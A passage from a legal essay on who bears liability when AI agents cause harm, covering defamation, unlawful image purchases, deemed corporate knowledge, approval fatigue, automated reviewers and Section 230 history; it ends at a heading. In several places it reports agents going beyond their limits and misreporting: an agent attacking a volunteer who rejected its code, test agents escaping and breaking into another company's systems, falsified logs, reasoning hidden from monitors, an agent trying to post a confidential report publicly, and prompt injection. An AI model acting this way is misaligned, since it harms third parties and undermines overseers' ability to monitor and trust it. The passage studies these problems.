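The claim against Air Canada was negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found separately that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, though people often cite the case as one of strict liability. The tribunal had little to go on besides the wrong answer and the page that contradicted it, because the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked. That omission is partly why the airline lost, so a company that could show careful testing might do better.

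In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel, Germany, heard a case about a website that uses software to collect official notices about companies. The software had matched a notice to the wrong company, and the site reported that a healthy business faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that no human had taken part. The court treated the false report as the operator's own because the operator had deliberately chosen to have software do this work.

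In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over its chatbot Grok. Grok's account on X had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning association, gets government money, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. xAI now has to make sure its AI doesn't repeat the claim, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports. In 2026 a Bavarian court made a similar order over a claim in a search engine's AI-written overview that a company lured customers into subscription traps.

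These rulings matter for deciding whose statement it is, but they don't show that ignorance is irrelevant to damages. Under German law, a person can get an injunction against a false factual statement without proving any fault, while damages normally require intent or carelessness. An order to stop is easier to justify without asking what the operator knew, because it burdens an innocent operator relatively little. The order also ends the operator's ignorance. After the Hamburg ruling, xAI can't say that nobody told it about Campact.

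### Replacing the state of mind

Several American scholars would keep the wrongs that require knowledge but change what a victim has to prove when the actor is an AI. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the worry that if liability turns on intention and AI programs have none, using a program could become a way to avoid liability. They propose two remedies that the law already uses for people and companies:

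1. Courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
2. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

If a wrong already has a stricter standard, that standard still applies. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

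Their argument depends on the claim that the best reason for the law to ask about real states of mind is to protect human liberty. People who fear that a court will misjudge them hold back from saying and doing harmless things, so the law gives them some room for honest mistakes. An AI program doesn't hold back out of fear, so it needs no such room.

The obvious reply is that the person running the program may hold back, and how much that should count is partly a question of free speech law. Fairness between methods is also a problem. Suppose a small newspaper is liable for a false story about a senator only if someone knew it was false or seriously doubted it. If a reporter makes an honest but careless mistake, the newspaper owes nothing. If an AI agent writes the same sentence, carelessness in setting up the agent could be enough for liability under Ayres and Balkin's rule. The newspaper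 would then have a legal reason to prefer the reporter, even if the agent made fewer mistakes. The rule prevents people from lowering their duties by using AI, but it sometimes raises those duties.

Despite its reputation, this view is also a negligence rule for most purposes, because the principal is liable only for harm that reasonable people would have prevented.

Gervais and Nay are more willing to treat the agent's behavior itself as intentional, though only for a particular legal claim and never to blame the machine. They list five factors, which the table applies to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh and to the retailer's agent.

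| Factor | The agent that attacked Shambaugh | The retailer's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy: how far the agent went beyond what a human directed | Far. The operator wanted bug fixes and got a personal attack. | Not far. The retailer asked for 500 images and got them. |
| Persistence: whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing a goal | It met a rejection by researching the person who had rejected it. | No sign of this, as nothing got in its way. |
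| Reliance: whether its design leads people to trust it | Some readers believed the article. | The victims never dealt with it. |
| Opacity: whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted | Hard to judge without the operator's records. | Fairly clear, as the log has both the note and the payment. |
| Context: whether the field is high-risk or the people vulnerable | An individual volunteer on the open internet, which is a borderline case. | Ordinary business. |

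These factors make the attack look much more intentional than the purchase, which matches most people's reaction. But they are better at showing purpose than knowledge. An agent can persistently try to discredit someone without knowing that a particular sentence is false. The retailer's problem is mostly whether anyone knew that the pictures were unlawful, and persistence has little to do with that. Opacity and context are reasons to hold somebody liable when proof is difficult or the stakes are high, not evidence of intention, and it might be clearer to call them that. Lee, Ryan and colleagues, writing for the law firm Jones Walker, add that the five factors aren't yet part of any recognized legal test.

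Gervais and Nay also report that in fifty trials where they caused one failure after another, no agent drifted from its goal, though some gave up. An AI coding tool designed, ran and first assessed these experiments under controlled conditions with little human direction, so they illustrate the argument more than they prove it. But they make it harder for a deployer to say that nobody could have expected an agent to look for a way around an obstacle.

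### Inferring fault from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan prefers to keep the negligence standard and make negligence easier to prove. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, the passerby can show negligence without knowing who stacked the barrels, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction, and Ramakrishnan would extend it to AI models that behave in clearly flawed ways.

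Normally, a judge dismisses a negligence claim if the plaintiff has no evidence of what the defendant did wrong. Under this proposal, evidence of the malfunction is enough to get the claim to a jury, which may decide for the plaintiff without any expert witness, though it may also decide for the defendant. This helps plaintiffs because the experts who understand these models often work for the developers, used to work for them, or rely on them for access.

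Courts could recognize a malfunction in either of two ways:

- The model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human had done it.
- The model violated a clear expectation of safety that its user or other people had.

An agent that invents accusations against a volunteer might meet both tests. Buying 500 photographs from a dubious seller would probably meet neither, since careful human buyers do that too.

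The proposal concerns developers. It is harder to infer that the person using the agent was careless, because a model can malfunction badly even when its user did everything right. A court could still draw the inference against an operator who controlled the instructions, the publishing account and the level of supervision. *Moffatt* comes close to this, since the tribunal inferred a lack of care from a wrong answer and an unhelpful defendant.

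### AB 316 and the Product Liability Directive

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, is much narrower than strict liability, though it often comes up in discussions of it. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a civil case on the ground that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, argue that others were at fault, and raise any other defense they have.

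If Shambaugh sued the operator in California, AB 316 would bar the operator from arguing that they aren't responsible because the agent wrote the article by itself, a defense that was probably weak already. The operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the article, or that they didn't know it was false. A plaintiff who had to prove knowledge before AB 316 still has to prove it now.

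The EU's new Product Liability Directive does impose liability without fault, but on manufacturers rather than principals. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, though a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Member countries must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

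The directive covers manufacturers, component makers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online platforms. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. A business that only uses an agent does not count as its manufacturer, and writing instructions for the agent is unlikely to change that. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

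Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms: death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The list doesn't include a ruined reputation or the unauthorized use of a photograph. So the most important new strict liability law for AI would help if an agent disabled someone's heating and the pipes burst, but it would do almost nothing in either of the two test cases.

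### Small users, crimes and insurance

Strict liability might lead careful private users to give up harmless projects, including some that benefit others, because a person with one agent can't treat an occasional payout as a cost of business the way a large retailer can. An agent that really did fix bugs in free scientific software would help thousands of strangers, none of whom would pay its operator. Ramakrishnan makes this objection about developers, arguing that negligence takes better account of benefits to other people, while strict liability makes the person who provides those benefits pay for all of the harm.

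Strict liability also deters the wrong small users, because it worries a cautious homeowner who could lose the house but does little to deter a careless user with no savings. Someone with $20,000 who runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 million of harm creates $2,000 of expected harm, but can lose only $20,000, or $20 on average. Compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund, both of which Gervais and Nay suggest, would reduce this problem.

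The objection about crime is simpler and mostly succeeds. Gervais and Nay accept that a machine can't deserve punishment, and they think criminal law should be a backstop, aimed at people who knowingly expose others to unjustifiable risks. A person who releases an agent into hospitals after seeing it falsify records has made a choice worth punishing. A person whose agent unexpectedly downloads illegal pictures has made no such choice, and convicting them because they benefited from the agent would punish bad luck. Defenders of strict liability lose little by conceding this, since their best arguments are about who should bear a loss.

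Insurance is a bigger problem, because much of the case for strict liability assumes that principals can buy it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One clause excludes only "personal and advertising injury", the part of the policy that covers libel, invasions of privacy and copyright infringement in advertisements. Both test cases fall under that coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

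These clauses are optional, so many businesses still have cover, often without knowing how far it goes. Douglas cites a report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risks sits in "silent" policies, which neither include nor exclude those risks. Lior expects insurers to adapt these policies rather than exclude AI broadly, but she thinks it may take a major loss to make them act. Private users are usually worse off, because a standard American home insurance policy covers injuries and property damage but not libel, unless the owner buys an extension.

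Insurance does give one reason to prefer strict liability to deemed knowledge. General business policies normally exclude advertising injuries that the insured inflicted while knowing that it was violating someone's rights. If a court deems a company to have known, its insurer may refuse to pay, and the victim may get less. The insurer has no such argument if the court orders compensation without any finding about knowledge.

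### What strict liability does in the two cases

The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh would have to accept the article as their own. Writing for the blog was part of the agent's assigned work. A human assistant might have written such an article out of private spite like the supermarket auditor's, but this agent had no private affairs and was reacting to the rejection of work the operator had told it to submit. A German court would probably order the operator to take the article down without asking whether they had read it.

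Damages are less certain. An American defamation claim usually requires at least carelessness about the truth, so treating the article as the operator's own publication isn't enough. Shambaugh would have to show that the operator was careless, which the instructions would help him do, or the law would have to drop the fault requirement for AI agents, if the Constitution allows that.

The retailer would pay for all the unlawful pictures, whether or not any sub-agent had noticed complaints, and even if the seller had shown it 500 perfectly forged consent forms. This is already the rule for copyright and for compensation under New York's advertising law. The retailer's ignorance would still protect it from exemplary damages, and its staff from prosecution. California's comparable statute applies only to someone who "knowingly uses" another person's picture, so the people in the photographs would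 need either a different claim or an answer to the question of what the retailer knew, which strict liability was supposed to remove.

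## How much a deployer can find out, and at what cost

Except under strict liability, a court deciding what to hold against the retailer has to consider what the retailer could have found out. A duty to check covers only checks worth making, and even a charge of willful blindness is more convincing if the retailer could have confirmed its suspicion in a minute. AI has greatly reduced the work some checks take, since software can search in seconds a log that would take a person days to read. But the software makes mistakes, and people have to deal with its results.

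### A score for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure how well a company can find things out and to say when it should count as knowing them. Like Diamantis, he treats a company's information systems as part of its mind. On this view, a fact the company could retrieve in milliseconds is almost as present to it as something an employee remembers, and much more present than a fact that would take a team of archivists months to find.

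His score for a fact has two parts, speed and reliability. The speed part is

1 / (1 + *T*/τ⋆)

where *T* is the average time the check takes and τ⋆ is a reference time that suits the context. An instant check gets 1, a check that takes exactly the reference time gets 0.5, and slower checks get less.

The reliability part covers three ways a check can go wrong. The search may miss the right document (retrieval error), a language model may misreport what the document contains (generation error), and the last step, which is supposed to confirm the answer, may get it wrong (verification error). If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

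(1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

The score is the speed part times the reliability part. If it reaches a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact.

Suppose that before paying the image seller, the retailer could have had a model search the log for complaints about it. The search takes 15 seconds and the reference time is 60 seconds, so the speed part is 1/(1 + 15/60) = 0.8. If the three error rates are 5, 2 and 4 percent, the reliability part is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.894, and the score is 0.8 × 0.894 = 0.715. With a threshold of 0.7, the retailer counts as knowing about the complaints. If the same search took 120 seconds, the speed part would fall to 0.333 and the score to 0.298, so the retailer would not count as knowing.

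When a company has several ways to check a fact, Perrier uses the score of the best one. The threshold can vary with the stakes and the legal standard.

Perrier wants the error rates to come from tests, and he wants pessimistic figures. Suppose the retailer tried the confirming step on 200 old cases and it got 4 percent of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical formula, then gives 95 percent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 12.7 percent. Using that figure instead of 4 percent lowers the score to 0.65. Even if we take the other two error rates as exact, the retailer would need about 3,700 test cases to bring the score back above 0.7. So by this measure, a company that barely tests its tools knows less than one that tests them well. Perrier deals with this by treating reliance on an untested system as a fault in itself.

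### From the score to the legal standards

Perrier matches the score to the states of mind that courts already use. The table applies his definitions to the image purchase.

| Legal standard | Condition in Perrier's model | At the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | The company ran a check that passes a high threshold on pessimistic error rates. | Someone ran the search and saw the complaints. |
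| Constructive knowledge | The company ran no check, but its best available one would have passed. | The search was available and nobody ran it. |
| Willful blindness | A nearly free and nearly certain check existed, and the company deliberately avoided it. | A manager who distrusted the seller told staff not to search. |
| Recklessness | The company relied on a check that it knew to be unreliable, or had never tested. | Staff knew that the search missed most complaints and trusted it anyway. |
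| Negligence | The company is generally bad at finding out facts that matter legally. | The retailer had no way of searching for complaints about any seller. |

In his own example of willful blindness, a regulator has told a financial firm that certain payment patterns often indicate sanctions evasion. A query would find these patterns in seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit. Few people would hesitate to call this willful blindness. The warning suggests what the manager believed, and the order shows deliberate avoidance, so both of the *Global-Tech* requirements are probably met. The score adds only that the manager can't claim checking was too burdensome.

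The speed part suits constructive knowledge, because the law shouldn't expect people to spend a month looking for something they have little reason to suspect. It doesn't suit actual knowledge, because if an employee spends a month in the archives and finds proof that the pictures are unlawful, the retailer knows. On the figures above, the speed part would exclude even an infallible check that took more than about 26 seconds.

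Another of Perrier's examples confuses knowing that a device is unsafe with not knowing whether it is safe. A medical device maker's monitoring system finds that a device fails more often than its safety limit allows, and he describes this as a low score for the claim that the device is safe. But a low score should mean that the company can't tell whether the device is safe.

### Two invented firms

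Perrier tested the model on two imaginary companies with the same 62 documents, which he had created himself. Some of them contained incriminating facts in corporate euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. He put four questions to each company, one for each of the first four standards in the table, and set the threshold at 0.7. LegacyCorp searched the documents by keyword. ModernCorp used software that searches by meaning, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 read the results and answer the question.

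ModernCorp scored 0.83 on all four questions. LegacyCorp scored zero on the questions about constructive knowledge and willful blindness, because its keywords didn't match the euphemisms. On the other two questions, it found the right documents in about six seconds but still failed, scoring 0.63 and 0.62.

Those two failures come from the choice of reference time, which the scores imply was about 10 seconds. With a reference time of 60 seconds, LegacyCorp's 5.9-second search would have scored 0.91 and passed easily. A court cannot tell from the model which reference time to use, yet here that choice determines whether a firm that found the right answer counts as having known it.

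The simulation is otherwise too simple to prove much, and Perrier calls it a toy. The search times came from assumptions about how each kind of search slows down as an archive grows, and every error rate was either 0 or 1. When he ran the experiment 15 more times, he varied only the search times. In another test, LegacyCorp's search time grew from 6 seconds for 60 documents to more than 100 seconds for 1,000, while ModernCorp's hardly changed, but this follows from the same assumptions. He also found that ModernCorp would fall below the threshold, despite its fast search, if its final check erred more than about 15 percent of the time.

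The simulation does illustrate one reason a company might put off buying better search software. Both firms had the same records, but the one with the better software counted as knowing more.

It also relies on hindsight, as any lawsuit would, because someone chose the questions after planting the answers. A photographer who sues the retailer will say the retailer could easily have found out that Newname used to be called Oldname. That search takes ten seconds once we know to look for the old name, but before the purchase nobody knew to ask.

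A fairer measure would include the cost of asking every question a careful buyer might ask. Software can answer a thousand questions from a log very cheaply. But if it wrongly answers "yes" to 1 percent of them, each purchase produces about ten false alarms.

### A thousand flags for ten harmful posts

False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents write 100,000 posts and messages a month, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Many companies would be pleased with a filter this good.

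On average the filter flags 9.5 of the harmful posts and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is 1 percent of them. If a person needs three minutes to judge each flag, reviewing all 1,009 or so takes about 50 hours a month. At $60 an hour, that costs about $3,000, or $320 for each harmful post found.

Perrier's score doesn't account for how common harmful posts are. Because the filter takes a fraction of a second and rarely makes a mistake, the company would score at least 0.95 on whether any particular post is harmful, and it would count as knowing about nearly all ten harmful posts. Yet a flag picked at random has a less than 1 percent chance of being right. If 1,000 of the 100,000 posts were harmful, the same filter would produce 950 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so almost half of its flags would be right.

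A second filter can reduce the work. If a slower, more careful model rereads the 1,009 flags and keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 59 remain. A person can review those in three hours, though the second filter loses one more harmful post. The calculation assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which may be optimistic if developers trained both on similar data.

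### Whether an unread flag is knowledge

Suppose one of the 1,009 flags concerned a post that falsely accused a plumber of theft, and nobody opened the flag. The plumber sues, and his lawyer finds a record, made on the day of the post, marking it as possibly defamatory. That record looks terrible for the company if the jury doesn't know about the other 1,008 flags.

The flag by itself is not knowledge on any sensible definition. No human was aware of it, and someone who saw only the flag would have had little reason to think the post was harmful. It also fits poorly with Chopra and White's conditions, because they require information to come from a reliable process and flags like this one are wrong 99 times in 100.

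But a small chance of harm can be a good reason to look. In the earlier example, the $250 check on the image seller was worth making if the chance of unlawful pictures was above about one in 600. A flag that is right once in 106 times puts the chance well above that, so the check is worth making even though the flag is almost certainly a false alarm.

It seems best to treat an unread flag as a reason to look, and to judge the company by how it handles flags in general. If the company should have opened a particular flag by the time the harm happened, it should count as knowing what it would have seen. The table gives some likely answers.

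| What happened to the flag | What the company should count as knowing |
| --- | --- |
| It waited two days while staff worked through more serious flags. | Nothing about the post |
| It sat for six months in a queue that nobody ever opened. | Whatever a three-minute look would have shown |
| The filter's flags of this kind were usually right, and a manager who knew this ignored them all. | That the post was probably harmful |
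| An employee thought the flag was probably right and deleted it so as not to find out. | That the post was harmful, through willful blindness |

A three-minute look would have shown that the company had accused a plumber of theft, but perhaps not that he was innocent. After reading a flag, a deployer often has to investigate further to learn the facts.

The retailer's unread note was a much better warning than a filter's flag because the sub-agent wrote it in ordinary English about a particular seller, after reading complaints about that seller. The note would be a weaker warning if the sub-agent wrote similar ones about every second seller, so a court should ask how often its notes had proved correct. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is in a different position, because they read the agent's report of negative feedback and replied to it.

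### Approving without reading

A deployer can also find out what an agent is doing by having it ask for permission, one of the features Yao wants to require. The best figures on how well this works come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands, and users approved 97 percent of the requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue", meaning that people who see too many requests stop paying close attention.

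Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate might only mean that there was little to refuse. To find out, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

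The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about the consequences, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated reviewer. Still, approvals would look like a strong safeguard only if a more realistic study found people to be several times as vigilant.

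In the experiment, 910 people approved a dangerous command. A log of their sessions would make it look as if they had all knowingly authorized something dangerous, when most of them probably hadn't taken in what it was. An approval in a log is therefore weak evidence of actual knowledge. It's better evidence that the person should have known, since the command was on the screen and courts usually hold people to contracts they signed without reading.

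People seem to pay more attention to questions that come up less often and matter more. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be disagreements about design rather than safety. But a retailer would probably learn more from one question about the seller just before payment than from 500 requests to approve a picture.

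Many users have turned the requests off. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the checks, and 62 percent of users have at least once used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer directly. By June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written rules to approve some of these commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

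Someone who does this knows that they aren't watching the agent. On the narrow view, that counts for little, because it isn't knowledge of any particular wrong. On the view that deployers have a duty to check, it is good evidence of carelessness, unless something else is doing the checking.

### How good the automated reviewers are

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used a separate model to do this checking for individual customers and small teams. The model examines each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

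Anthropic gave this reviewer the same dangerous commands as the human testers, and the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. It did as well late in a session as at the beginning. The humans caught only six commands that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in which the automated reviewer was on. Both figures rely on a model's grading, and because users chose their own settings, some of the difference may reflect who chose which.

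The reviewer does worse against attacks designed to get past it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempt succeeded against recent Claude models with the reviewer on, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar reviewer. An attack counted as successful if it irreversibly harmed the user, such as through fraud or data theft. An image seller's hidden instruction to leave out complaints would be a subtler attack, so the retailer can't infer much from these results about whether it would work.

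One incident inside Anthropic resembled the problem of an agent publishing something without being asked. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to put it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

A reviewer can spot a confidential report going to a public site much more easily than a false sentence about a real person. A purchase order for a photograph doesn't show that the person pictured never consented to appear in it. So a deployer shouldn't assume that a reviewer that stops 89 percent of dangerous commands would also stop 89 percent of defamatory posts or unlawful purchases.

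The reviewer seems to create little extra work. Anthropic's engineers report that it blocked about 0.4 percent of harmless actions in real use. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

### What the log leaves out

Reviewing a log works only if the log is complete and accurate, and agents can sometimes tamper with it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the research organization METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. The agents were experimental and in a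 hacking exercise, so a purchasing agent is much less likely to tamper with its log. A deployer can avoid the problem cheaply by storing the log where the agent can't edit it.

OpenAI said that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning wasn't running at the time, but would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI could have run that monitor then, the case is a clear example of what Perrier means by constructive knowledge.

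Even an accurate log contains only what the agent wrote and did. The experiment by Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and this may become a bigger problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

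Researchers are trying to read a model's internal computation directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description. They train a second copy to turn the description back into numbers. If the result is close to the original list, the description must have kept much of the information.

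Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to look for hidden problems and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards only the accuracy of the reconstructed numbers, so a description can still be wrong, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Lindsey writes that, as models' written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what they are doing, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect their internal activity directly.

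A retailer that uses a model over the internet can't run such a monitor, because only the company hosting the model can see its internal activity. The retailer therefore shouldn't be deemed to know what a monitor would have shown, though the developer might be. People who run open models on their own computers could try one, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for some popular models, but that would be a lot to expect of a hobbyist.

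The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effects and limits that researchers poorly understand. This makes Perrier's approach hard to apply, because his score needs an error rate for each step, and for many kinds of monitoring nobody has a trustworthy one.

### Published error rates as notice

When someone publishes a measured error rate, deployers find it harder to say that the errors surprised them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. It calls this the hallucination rate. The table combines figures from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

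| Model | Developer | Published | Guessing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

These rates cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and they give the share of those on which it guessed. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent of the questions right and guessed on 11 percent of the other 42 percent, so it guessed wrong on fewer than 5 percent of all the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses much more readily, but it also knows more than almost any other model, so it has fewer occasions to guess. A lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that its 59 percent rate means it invents 59 percent of what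 it writes.

Still, suppose that in December 2026 a company uses an agent to write profiles of local business owners, and the agent, built on one of the models that guess most, invents a bankruptcy. The company could hardly argue that an invented fact was unforeseeable. It might also have to explain why it didn't use a model that guesses less, though it may not have had access to one, since Google at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

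The figures are a strong reason to say that a person, or at least a second program with access to public records, should have checked the sentence about the bankruptcy. They don't show that the company knew the sentence was false.

How much notice a published figure gives also depends on the deployer. A company that chooses AI models for a living should be reading these tests, and the developers certainly know about them. A hobbyist may never have heard of Artificial Analysis, and a warning on the setup screen would give them much better notice. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh couldn't have seen these figures, because they appeared at least eight months after the article.

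Anthropic's experiment also gives deployers notice. Since August 2026, companies whose main safeguard is an employee who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day have had public evidence that this employee will miss most dangerous requests.

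## Whether deemed knowledge makes deployers check more or less

A retailer that counts as knowing whatever is in its log can protect itself by reading the log and acting on the warnings, or by not keeping a log. Supporters of imputation expect the first response. DeMott argued that a principal has a reason to prefer quiet agents if it escapes liability when its agent keeps quiet, and imputation removes that reason. Critics expect the second because they think a company that has to answer for everything in its records will keep fewer of them.

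Diamantis describes a similar choice for companies with human staff. A company that is liable for the sum of what its employees know may as well collect and use the information, since keeping it scattered no longer protects the company. But this incentive works best for information that staff can't help having. A bank can't stop its tellers from noticing who is at the counter, whereas a deployer can tell an AI agent to look only at the price.

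### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

American internet companies faced a version of this choice in the 1990s. CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville, which another company wrote and uploaded. Rumorville called a competing product a "new start-up scam", and the competitor sued CompuServe for libel. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a bookstore or a library, which is liable for defamatory material only if it knows or has reason to know of it. CompuServe won because it had no opportunity to review Rumorville before it appeared, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that CompuServe had reason to suspect anything.

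Prodigy, CompuServe's main rival, advertised itself as a service for families. It had content guidelines, screening software, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user accused a brokerage firm, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud on one of Prodigy's bulletin boards. Prodigy said that it couldn't review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge nevertheless held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had chosen to control what users posted. Publishers can be liable for a statement without knowing that they published it, so Prodigy was worse off than CompuServe for having tried to remove bad posts. (The accusation was accurate. The firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, was later convicted of securities fraud and became the subject of *The Wolf of Wall Street*.)

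The judge considered whether his ruling would make other services give up moderation. According to the edited opinion in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for a course on internet law, he expected the market to compensate services for the extra liability, since some customers wanted a family-oriented service. That reasoning is sound when the people who benefit from moderation are paying customers, but it fits most AI agents poorly, because the volunteer whom an agent attacks, or the person shown in a picture it buys, pays the deployer nothing for being careful.

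Congress changed the law before this disagreement was settled. Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman, had used both services, and he writes (2020) that the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling created a "perverse incentive" to run a service on which anything goes. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment that the House passed by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. It became Section 230 of the Communications Act in February 1996. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and services are not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. The conference report, reproduced on Eric Goldman's blog in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one specific purpose. There were others, and *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (2023) warns against treating the purpose as fixed,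 because the motives varied as the bill moved through Congress.

This history doesn't prove that deemed knowledge discourages checking, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The new law came only about nine months after the Prodigy ruling, so we know what Congress feared but not how the services would have responded if the ruling had stood. Prodigy's problem was also unusually severe, because it became liable for every post on its boards, including those its screening could never have caught.

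### Liability after a complaint

A milder rule would make a service liable only for posts it knew about. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted fake ads on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that made light of the attack. The ads listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but more ads appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

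In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected, for the Fourth Circuit, Zeran's argument that Section 230 still left a service liable once it had notice. He predicted that services liable on notice would remove whatever anyone complained about, because they could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting it. He also predicted that they would stop screening, because screening would only give them notice more often. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues instead that leaving services liable as distributors would have encouraged screening.

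Wilkinson's two predictions depend on different ways of learning about a problem. Liability for ignoring complaints may lead to too many removals, but it doesn't discourage a company from looking for problems, because complaints arrive whether or not it looks. Liability for what the company finds through its own monitoring gives it a reason not to monitor. A deployer could therefore be required to respond to every serious outside complaint without losing its reason to monitor its agent.

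English law took a middle course. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a defendant that is not the author, editor or publisher of a statement has a defense if it took reasonable care and neither knew nor had reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication. In *Godfrey v Demon*, an internet provider could have deleted a posting after Laurence Godfrey complained on January 17, 1997, but did not. He sued only for the period after that date, and the court held that the defense was unavailable. The reasonable-care condition matters most here because a company can't get the defense merely by staying ignorant.

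### When monitoring gets a company caught

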